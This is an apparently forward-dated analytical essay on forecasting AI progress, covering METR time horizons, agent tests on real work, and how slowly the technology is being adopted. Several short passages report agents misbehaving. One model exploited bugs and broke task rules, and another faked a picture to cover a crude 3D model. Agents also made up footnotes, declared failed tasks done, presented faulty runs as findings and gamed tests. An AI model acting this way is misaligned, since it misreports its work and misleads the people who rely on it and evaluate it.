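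METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to The Information's reporting, as given in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), it put the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Some coverage obscured the acceleration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, but METR had reported seven.

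### From five hours to a year of work

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. Going from the five-hour horizon of December 2025 to a 2,000-hour horizon is a 400-fold increase, or about 8.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take about 60 months, until around January 2031. At four months per doubling, it would take about 35 months, until late 2028.

The calculation so far assumes a 50% success rate. Requiring 80% shortens the starting horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, reported a similar gap of roughly fivefold. If GPT-5's ratio applied to the five-hour model, that model would start at about 55 minutes and need 11.1 doublings.

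| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | January 2031 | June 2032 |
| 4 months | November 2028 | August 2029 |
| 3.6 months | July 2028 | April 2029 |

The stricter standard adds about 17 months on the slow trend and nine or ten on the fast ones. METR says the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the gap should stay roughly constant, but forecasters should check this for new models. A tenfold gap would delay the dates in the 50% column by 3.3 doublings, or almost two years on the slow trend.

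Eleven months later, the results favour the faster rates. Starting from five hours in December 2025, a seven-month doubling time implies a horizon of about 15 hours by November 2026, and a four-month doubling time implies about 34. The reported horizon is a work week, or about 40 hours, which is longer than either. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher's post from early 2026, notes that the old trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that forecasts made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative. From 40 hours in November 2026, reaching a year-long horizon would take another 5.6 doublings. Even if progress immediately fell back to the seven-month rate, that would happen in early 2030, almost a year sooner than in the earlier calculation.

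An error in the horizon itself affects such a forecast much less than an error in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or less than five months at the faster rate. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

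The meaning of a 2,000-hour horizon is less clear. METR counts something as a long task only if people could not easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Few year-long software projects both fit this definition and have a result that a program can score. Most involve colleagues, customers and goals that change. This is one reason forecasters who use the horizon to date the Automated Coder disagree about how long a horizon to require. A month would be a defensible choice. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 5.1 doublings from five hours. The seven-month trend reaches it in late 2028, and the four-month trend in August 2027.

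### Weak points in the measurement

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises almost as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

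This affects the choice between trends. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. The frontier crossed the easy stretch just when the trend seemed to accelerate, so a fit that starts in 2024 is steeper partly because of that crossing. The crossing can't explain all of the steepness, because the horizon still doubled about every four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, entirely above the easy stretch.

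The human times for long tasks are a bigger worry. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 suite that it rated at eight hours or more, and the other lengths are estimates. Faisal reports that most human times in the November update are also estimates. If the estimates are off by the same proportion at every length, the doubling time doesn't change, as in ErnestScribbler's analysis, but if they overestimate longer tasks by a larger proportion, the true doubling time is longer. For example, if five-hour tasks are labelled correctly but tasks labelled 40 hours would really take an expert 20, the growth between December 2025 and November 2026 would be two doublings instead of three, and the doubling time would be five and a half months instead of under four. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have recruited stronger people for harder tasks, a related bias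 that outsiders can't test without more of METR's data.

There are also few tasks near the frontier at any one time. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 in the range that mattered most for the leading models on the original suite, so one or two more successes could noticeably lengthen an agent's horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train on. The revised suite cut the upper limit on Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes that suite as nearly saturated.

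Cheating also became a problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs or broke the rules of the task more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

These problems are far too small to account for the growth in task length from one hour to a work week in less than two years. But they make it hard to tell whether task length doubles every 3.6 months or every five, and that difference shifts the projected date of a year-long horizon at 50% success by about a year.

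### Whether rising costs will slow the trend

A trend can also stop even if it was measured correctly. Ord makes the most developed argument that this one would stop, and Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, gives that argument as a main reason forecasters became more cautious that year.

Reasoning models improved partly because they reasoned better and partly because developers let them think for much longer before answering. Wiblin, relying on Ord's analysis, attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement to the extra thinking time. Earlier models spent almost no time thinking, so developers could increase it many times over. Going from one minute of thinking to ten or a hundred for every question would need more chips than exist. Wiblin sees the same problem in METR's chart, because the cost of running the agents rose along with the length of the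 tasks. An hour of an agent's time sometimes cost hundreds of dollars, perhaps as much as an hour of a human software engineer's time.

Developers could instead spend more on training, which they pay for once, but Ord thinks reinforcement learning uses computing power very inefficiently. In pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, it learns a little from each word. In reinforcement learning, it may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether the final answer was right, not where it went wrong. Ord estimates that a model might learn as little as a millionth as much per unit of compute in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. If so, the gains of 2024 and 2025 came from raising two inputs from almost nothing, and developers could not repeat them.

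Cost limits the trend in task length only when an agent's bill grows faster than the task, which weakens part of the cost argument. If the bill doubles when the task doubles in length, the cost of paying an engineer to do it doubles too, so the agent is just as competitive as before.

Better chips and more efficient models lower the price of a given result each year, and since 2023 the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen many times over. An agent that can do a week-long task only at ten times an engineer's price would match the engineer after one year if its price fell tenfold a year, or after 3.3 years if its price halved each year. Ord's argument therefore supports a delay between when an agent first completes a task and when it is worth paying for, with the length depending on how fast prices fall. METR's chart doesn't include this delay, because METR checks that its agents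 have a large enough budget to finish. The delay matters a good deal for a forecast of economic growth but less for the Automated Coder, because an AI company may gladly pay more than an engineer's wage for work that makes its next model arrive sooner.

The prediction that progress would slow has done badly so far. When Wiblin recorded his account in January 2026, he said he was not confident in it, because AI companies had always found something else to scale up. On METR's tasks, the doubling time reported for November 2026 is as short as those of 2025 or shorter. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that better methods made up for at least some of the limits Ord described. The limit on chips remains, however, and could still slow progress later in the decade.

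### Work that a program cannot score

The horizon is least informative about the kind of work at which the general-purpose agents of 2025 failed. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear standard of success. The people it times have little background knowledge of the tasks, so an eight-hour task is closer to a new contractor's first day than to a day's work by someone who knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks even within its original suite, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

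In its November update, METR tried to measure some of this. In one test, agents designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to use in their own work, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of conceptual arguments in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

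Faisal reports that METR graded Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had judged every model "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR's staff would adopt. Two grades a year apart are too few to establish a trend or a doubling time, and nobody knows how much more progress it would take to get from a borderline grade to a design that a researcher would be glad to have. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and the update contains only a few of them.

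Open-ended work is hard to score, and this probably also slows progress on it, because reinforcement learning works best on answers that a program can mark. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts may still disagree. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the new tests, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

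The dates in the table above are therefore forecasts for well-specified software work, and a forecaster should not apply them unchanged to the Superhuman AI Researcher or to AI that can do all white-collar work. A rough correction is to estimate how much shorter the horizon is on the work in question and add the time needed to close that gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that horizons at 80% success on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google are 33 to 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's data imply. That is a little over five doublings, which would add about a year and a half to a forecast if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about three years if they double every seven. The correction assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate, but Naam argues that horizons on real work are growing more slowly.

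## Testing agents on realistic work

Naam's correction starts from scores on software tasks and adjusts for what those tasks leave out. Researchers can also measure the difference directly by giving an agent work that somebody needed done and judging the result as an employer or client would.

These tests help explain the low use of general agents because they remove most obstacles to deployment. The researchers supply the files, accounts and permission to act, and no firm has to change its software or habits first, so an agent that still fails probably can't do the work.

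### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI's staff write reports, design charts and build data tools, and during 2026 they tried several times to have agents do this work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the November round, which tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index.

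The October round tested six slightly older models on tasks that staff do regularly (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and got about as much background as a new hire would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

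Epoch graded the output against a rubric of what it would check in an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. If a rubric has ten items and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting all ten, it would need to meet each item about 93% of the time.

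The agents did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

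Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that agents have mastered keeps the average score down, so a forecaster should track both the score and the number of dropped tasks.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, which came with dated forecasts. In February, Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from his own and his colleagues' work. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from survey data, but after two rounds of feedback with some forty comments in total, Ho still preferred to rewrite it from scratch. The last task was to copy a finished article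 from Google Docs into two publishing systems, which takes Ho about two hours. One agent opened the File menu and then reported that nothing had opened. Another copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

Ho gave each task a 5–10% chance of success by the end of 2026. He expected a 50% chance by late 2027 for the web page, mid-2028 for the copying and about the start of 2029 for the article, although he finds the article easier than the web page himself. He also expected METR's time horizon to reach about a day by the end of 2026, but it reached about a week. Well-specified software work therefore improved faster than he expected. But interactive tools and short research reports, which resemble two of his three tasks, were still below Epoch's standard in October.

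The copying task shows that general agents were weakest in 2025 at visual computer use, in which an agent works from images of the screen. Ho notes that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, though both double about twice a year. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would put computer use about three years behind.

Another Epoch test is more relevant to forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. This is a demanding comparison because the researchers picked a human project that had worked, and many human researchers given the same task would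 also have fallen short.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers many more kinds of work than Epoch's tasks, which come from one small organisation. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses freelance work such as architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. The index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. The averages are about 25 hours and $580, so a minority of large projects make up much of the total.

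An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1% and GPT-5 reached 1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. On 240 projects, those rates correspond to six, five and four successes, so the ranking means little. The low overall level is more informative, because clients had already written the briefs and nobody had to trust an agent with a bank card. Agents still fell short on more than 97% of projects, so friction can't have been the main reason people weren't using them for this kind of work in 2025.

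The rate has since risen about sixfold. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Fable 5, the highest measured up to then. The project counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
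| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some of the increase came from better working conditions. For the last three models, the Center provided more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor where needed, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The announcement gives no scores for the 2025 models under these conditions, so the share of the increase that came from the models themselves is unknown.

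Acceptable results were also expensive. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If every run had used the full budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, nearly five times the median fee, not including the cost of paying someone to check the results. Most runs cost less than $150, and prices fall quickly, but in July 2026 a client with a typical project had little reason to choose the agent.

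GPT-5.2 got very different results on two other tests of economically valuable work. Ho writes that it had reached parity with industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers tasks from many occupations. It scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks are tidier, while many of the freelance projects in the index require 3D models, video or audio that agents have to make and inspect with programs designed for people. Even the index leaves out much of a normal job, such as working out what a client should have asked for. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed both tests and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply full automation of digital professions.

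### Defects that automatic tests miss

Human grading is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks rely on programs to score the work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) graded the same agent work by program and by hand. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 requests for fixes or new features from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers had needed 1.3 hours for each on average. The agent did not see the tests that each human solution's author had written.

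The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time (95% interval ±19 points), close to what the model's one-hour time horizon would suggest. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 requests and judged that the project could not accept any of these attempts without substantial extra work, including four that had passed every test.

| Defect | Passed the tests (4 attempts) | Failed the tests (11 attempts) |
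|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 | 8 |
| Code verbose, fragile or hard to maintain | 2 | 7 |

Defects other than those in core function were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them. In one task, the agent wrote a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text without splitting an emoji. The function worked as well as the human-written one and passed 26 tests, but it was longer than necessary, did not use a helper function that the project already had, and lacked adequate tests and documentation.

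METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the attempts that had passed, a third of the 1.3 hours the maintainers took to do such tasks themselves. The average for all 15 attempts was 42 minutes, which would still save time. These estimates are hard to reconcile with METR's experiment in early 2025, in which AI made developers on these projects slower. They probably omit much of the work of finding the defects, since the reviewers had the finished human solution to compare against.

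Automatic judges can still overrate the work of stronger models. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set the judge's threshold so that its acceptance rate on earlier models matched that of human evaluators, about 3%. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it, which agents are still bad at. The judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order, so automatic scores are safer for comparing agents than for estimating how much work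 they can do.

### Small errors and long tasks

A report or an animation can take hundreds of steps, so even rare errors add up. If each step carries an independent probability *e* of a fatal error, the agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With 99% reliability and 100 steps, this is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The agent fails almost two-thirds of the time. To finish 90% of such tasks, it would have to be about 99.9% reliable at each step, which means making a tenth as many errors.

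When the error rate per step, *e*, is small, the probability of completing *n* steps is approximately exp(−*en*), as in Ord's half-life model, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can finish at any given success rate. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/*e* steps, which is 69 steps with a 1% error rate and 690 with a 0.1% rate. Someone watching an agent improve from 99% to 99.5% per step might barely notice, although it can now handle tasks twice as long. This is one way time horizons can grow at a steady exponential rate while users feel that agents are stuck.

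The calculation so far assumes that every error is fatal. If the agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the fatal error rate falls to *e*(1 − *r*). With a 1% error rate, repairing half of the errors raises the chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to 61%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as making a tenth as many errors. Even if each repair took ten extra steps, repairs would add only about ten steps to the whole task on average.

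An agent can only repair an error it has noticed. GPT-6 Astra did not notice that it had set its text limit too low, and it based its conclusions on the faulty runs. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports on a test of office tasks that span several applications. In one analysis, the agent had declared the task done in 72% of a Claude Opus model's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of a Gemini model's. Zapier sells automation software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. These percentages do not estimate 1 − *r*, because they leave out every error that an agent caught in time to finish correctly.

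The critic used for the Remote Labor Index is a second agent that looks for errors the worker missed, in an attempt to raise *r*. The Center found that this improved the results, but a critic with the same blind spots as the worker will miss the same errors, as the automatic judge did with GPT-5.5's fake picture.

Accumulated error can't explain all the failures. If it did, agents would do worse on longer projects, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. Agents finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person could do quickly. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail even on a short task, and better error recovery won't help. Progress on reliability may therefore produce rapid gains in some kinds of work and none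 in others.

### How these tests can mislead

Some of the samples are very small. None of the 15 attempts that METR reviewed was acceptable, but an agent with a true success rate of 18% would still fail 15 times in a row about one time in twenty. By the same calculation, the true rate for attempts that pass the tests could be as high as about 50%, because only four of the 15 had passed. The study is therefore good evidence that automatic tests overstate what agents can do, but it gives a poor estimate of how much. Epoch's October round averaged about two tasks per kind of work, too few to rank the kinds by difficulty. The Remote Labor Index is more reliable, though treating its projects as a random sample of freelance work still gives Fable 5 a range of about 11% to 21%.

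Graders who know that an agent did the work may look harder for faults. METR's reviewers knew this, and so did Ho, who was judging drafts meant to replace his own writing. Researchers could mix in unlabelled human work, which would also show how often people meet the standard. Ho says his own drafts usually get many comments from colleagues, so an employee's first attempt might not score 100% on Epoch's rubric either.

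Poor tools can make a capable model look incapable. METR used a basic scaffold in its grading study, spent only a few hours refining the instructions, and warned that better tools might produce substantially better results. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI programming between April and December 2025 came from tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which METR does not use when it tests models. The choice of model matters too. A commenter on *METR Research Update*, the version of the study on the forum LessWrong, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users want and gaming tests, and wanted to see the study repeated with another model.

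Results also go out of date quickly. METR published its comparison in August 2025, six months after the release of the model it tested. In November 2026, a reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article still gave 2.5% as the best score on the Remote Labor Index, four months after Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 15.8% may now be too low as well. Epoch repeated its own test within weeks to avoid this problem, and the newer models failed too.

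## Estimating how long adoption normally takes

Before an agent can do real work for a firm, the firm has to arrange the access that researchers provide in their tests, and then change how its staff work. These steps take time, so anyone forecasting a milestone that depends on wide use, such as economic growth above 5% a year, has to add this delay to the date when they expect AI to have the necessary ability.

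The usual length of the lag also affects what a forecaster can infer from low use of agents in 2025. If useful inventions normally spread slowly, first-year use should be low even for agents that work, so low use is weak evidence that the agents of 2025 weren't capable. It is strong evidence if firms would adopt a capable agent within months.

### How long electric motors took

The usual historical comparison is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by then. Edison built his first generating stations in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines within about two years, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Yet in 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.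 David put the halfway point of adoption about two decades later. Devine (1983) calculated that the share was about 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used a motor.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the odds of use, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by the same proportion each year. For motors, the odds were 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, in 1900 and 0.78/0.22, or 3.5, in 1929. That is a 67-fold increase in 29 years, or about 16% a year. The curve through those two points crosses 50% in 1920, which agrees with David's date. It takes 30 years to climb from 10% to 90%.

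David attributes the delay to the need to change factories along with their source of power. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, which drove each machine through belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shaft gained little. The large savings came from giving each machine its own motor, because buildings could then be lighter and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. An owner whose steam plant still ran well had good reason to wait. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's first power stations.

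Electrification is only one case, and it may have been slower than most, since David chose it to explain a delay. AI also needs no new factory buildings. A survey from August 2024 found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached 20% within three years of theirs. Chatbots were free to try, though, unlike personal computers, which were expensive. Most of the adults who used AI did so rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to a 2025 essay on AI adoption quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Devine's figures for motors are shares of all the power in use, so the closest comparison for AI is its share of working hours. By that measure, AI in 2024 was roughly where electric motors had been in the 1890s.

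### The four stages of "normal technology"

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI's effects will arrive over decades, through a series of stages that each have their own speed limit. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not mean that AI will matter little. Narayanan's slides of the same name, from a talk at a World Bank conference, give an example, a limit and a suitable measure for each stage.

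| Stage | Example | What limits the speed | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation, which turns methods into products | An AI code editor | The last steps to a finished product, and the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably | Uplift studies |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Time to learn the tools, and safety | Surveys |
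| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

The essay's examples show how a technology can pass one stage and stall at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but practicing law involves more than answering exam questions. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

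The early stages also depend on the later ones, because developers learn from how people use their products. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human within hours by playing against itself millions of times. Self-driving cars had to gather data on real roads, which took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to be more like driving than chess, so each round of improvement would have to wait for people to use the previous one. This is the main conflict between their model and the research route, in which AI companies improve their systems mostly by using them in-house.

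Narayanan and Kapoor expanded on this in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the ability has diffused only once people regularly use it for something that matters. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it mostly makes diffusion *feel* faster, since people have to decide about each new ability as soon as they hear of it.

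The guide also criticises readers who took up the theory because GPT-5 had disappointed them. Since the theory predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how much anyone believes it. This is consistent, but because the theory predicts slow uptake at every level of ability, forecasters can't use it to infer ability from slow uptake.

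Their more recent statements put less weight on what AI cannot do. In a July 2026 interview excerpted in Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), Narayanan said that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the work that nobody has specified, including deciding what to do next, because of "unknown unknowns". In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference the same month, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement intervenes. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will study what holds back AI's effects, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly those effects appear.

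The exception for self-improvement matters more now than it did in 2025 because METR estimates that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. Even with self-improvement, Narayanan does not think any laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work. But forecasters who assign substantial probability to compounding acceleration should not be very confident that the decades-long lag would apply in that scenario.

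### Adoption in late 2026

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years.

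Revenue gives a very different impression. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web.

These figures disagree mostly because they measure different stages of adoption. The Census and Gallup figures measure early adoption. A person who asks a chatbot one question every few months adds as much to Gallup's 53% as a programmer who runs agents all day, but the programmer may spend hundreds of times as much. Revenue can therefore multiply while the number of firms using AI rises gradually. Anthropic's 12-fold growth probably came largely from heavier use in fields that had already adopted AI, above all programming.

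Profit and productivity depend on adaptation, which comes last. If all the firms in an industry adopt the same tool, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor add that in law and scientific research, rivals can use the extra output against each other, so everyone produces more without much benefit to society. McKinsey's 37% is higher than the Census Bureau's quarter, although a company can hardly earn more from AI without using it, so the two surveys must reach different kinds of companies. A forecaster should follow each survey over time and not compare their levels.

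A short calculation shows why the productivity figures have barely moved. The estimate for 2024 was that using AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or about 25% more output per hour of AI use. If the 16% of employees who now use AI daily do so for a quarter of their hours, they use it for 4% of all working hours, and the same 25% gain raises productivity by about 1% in total. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT came out, that is about 0.25 points a year, too little to see in a statistic that varies by more than that between quarters.

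The same arithmetic applies to the growth milestone. Even if people used AI in every working hour, a 25% gain spread over ten years would add only about 2.3 points a year to growth, and most rich economies would still fall short of 5%. Sustained growth above 5% therefore needs both wide use and AI that adds far more per hour than the chatbots of 2024. Forecasters should also check where growth comes from, because investment in the AI build-out can raise it before anyone has put the new data centres to productive use. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios, but that partly reflected such investment.

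### The argument that slow uptake shows missing ability

Dwarkesh Patel dismisses diffusion lag as an excuse. His argument begins with a point from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants find a place in an economy immediately, and that however they do it, AGI will be able to do it too.

Patel adds that such an AI would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up the skills of the AI workers already there. Hiring people is risky because employers cannot easily tell good candidates from bad ones and mistakes are expensive, but a firm could start another copy of an AI that had proved itself. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so they would take on AI workers even faster. Because they haven't done so outside coding, Patel concludes that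 the models lack the necessary abilities.

The comparison with immigrants is strongest for jobs in which a firm needs nobody's permission. Even able people may not enter regulated work quickly, since an engineer who moves abroad needs a visa and a doctor may wait years for a licence to practise. Once an immigrant has the job, her employer knows whom to hold responsible for mistakes, and courts have long experience of such cases. When an agent makes a mistake, the people who use it are responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. A vendor could speed up adoption by accepting liability, but it would do so only if its agent rarely made mistakes, which again depends on the agent's ability.

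Patel's AI worker could read a company's files in minutes only if the company let it. Employers usually give new employees more access as they come to trust them, and they have an extra reason to be careful with agents, which may obey instructions planted by an attacker. Still, firms give outside contractors access to sensitive systems every day, so this looks like a delay of months or a few years. Second Thoughts also notes that much of what a firm's employees know isn't in its files. A good recruit learns it by watching and asking questions. If an agent can't do that, the missing knowledge supports Patel's argument.

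Firms have also arranged their work around human staff, and AI may speed up a part of the work that isn't causing the delay. A drug company that finds promising molecules twice as fast still has to run clinical trials that take years. Such delays limit AI's effect on output more than its uptake, since the company would still buy cheaper research if it could. Patel could therefore be right that firms would rush to buy human-like AI labour, and Narayanan and Kapoor could also be right that the economy would take much longer to change.

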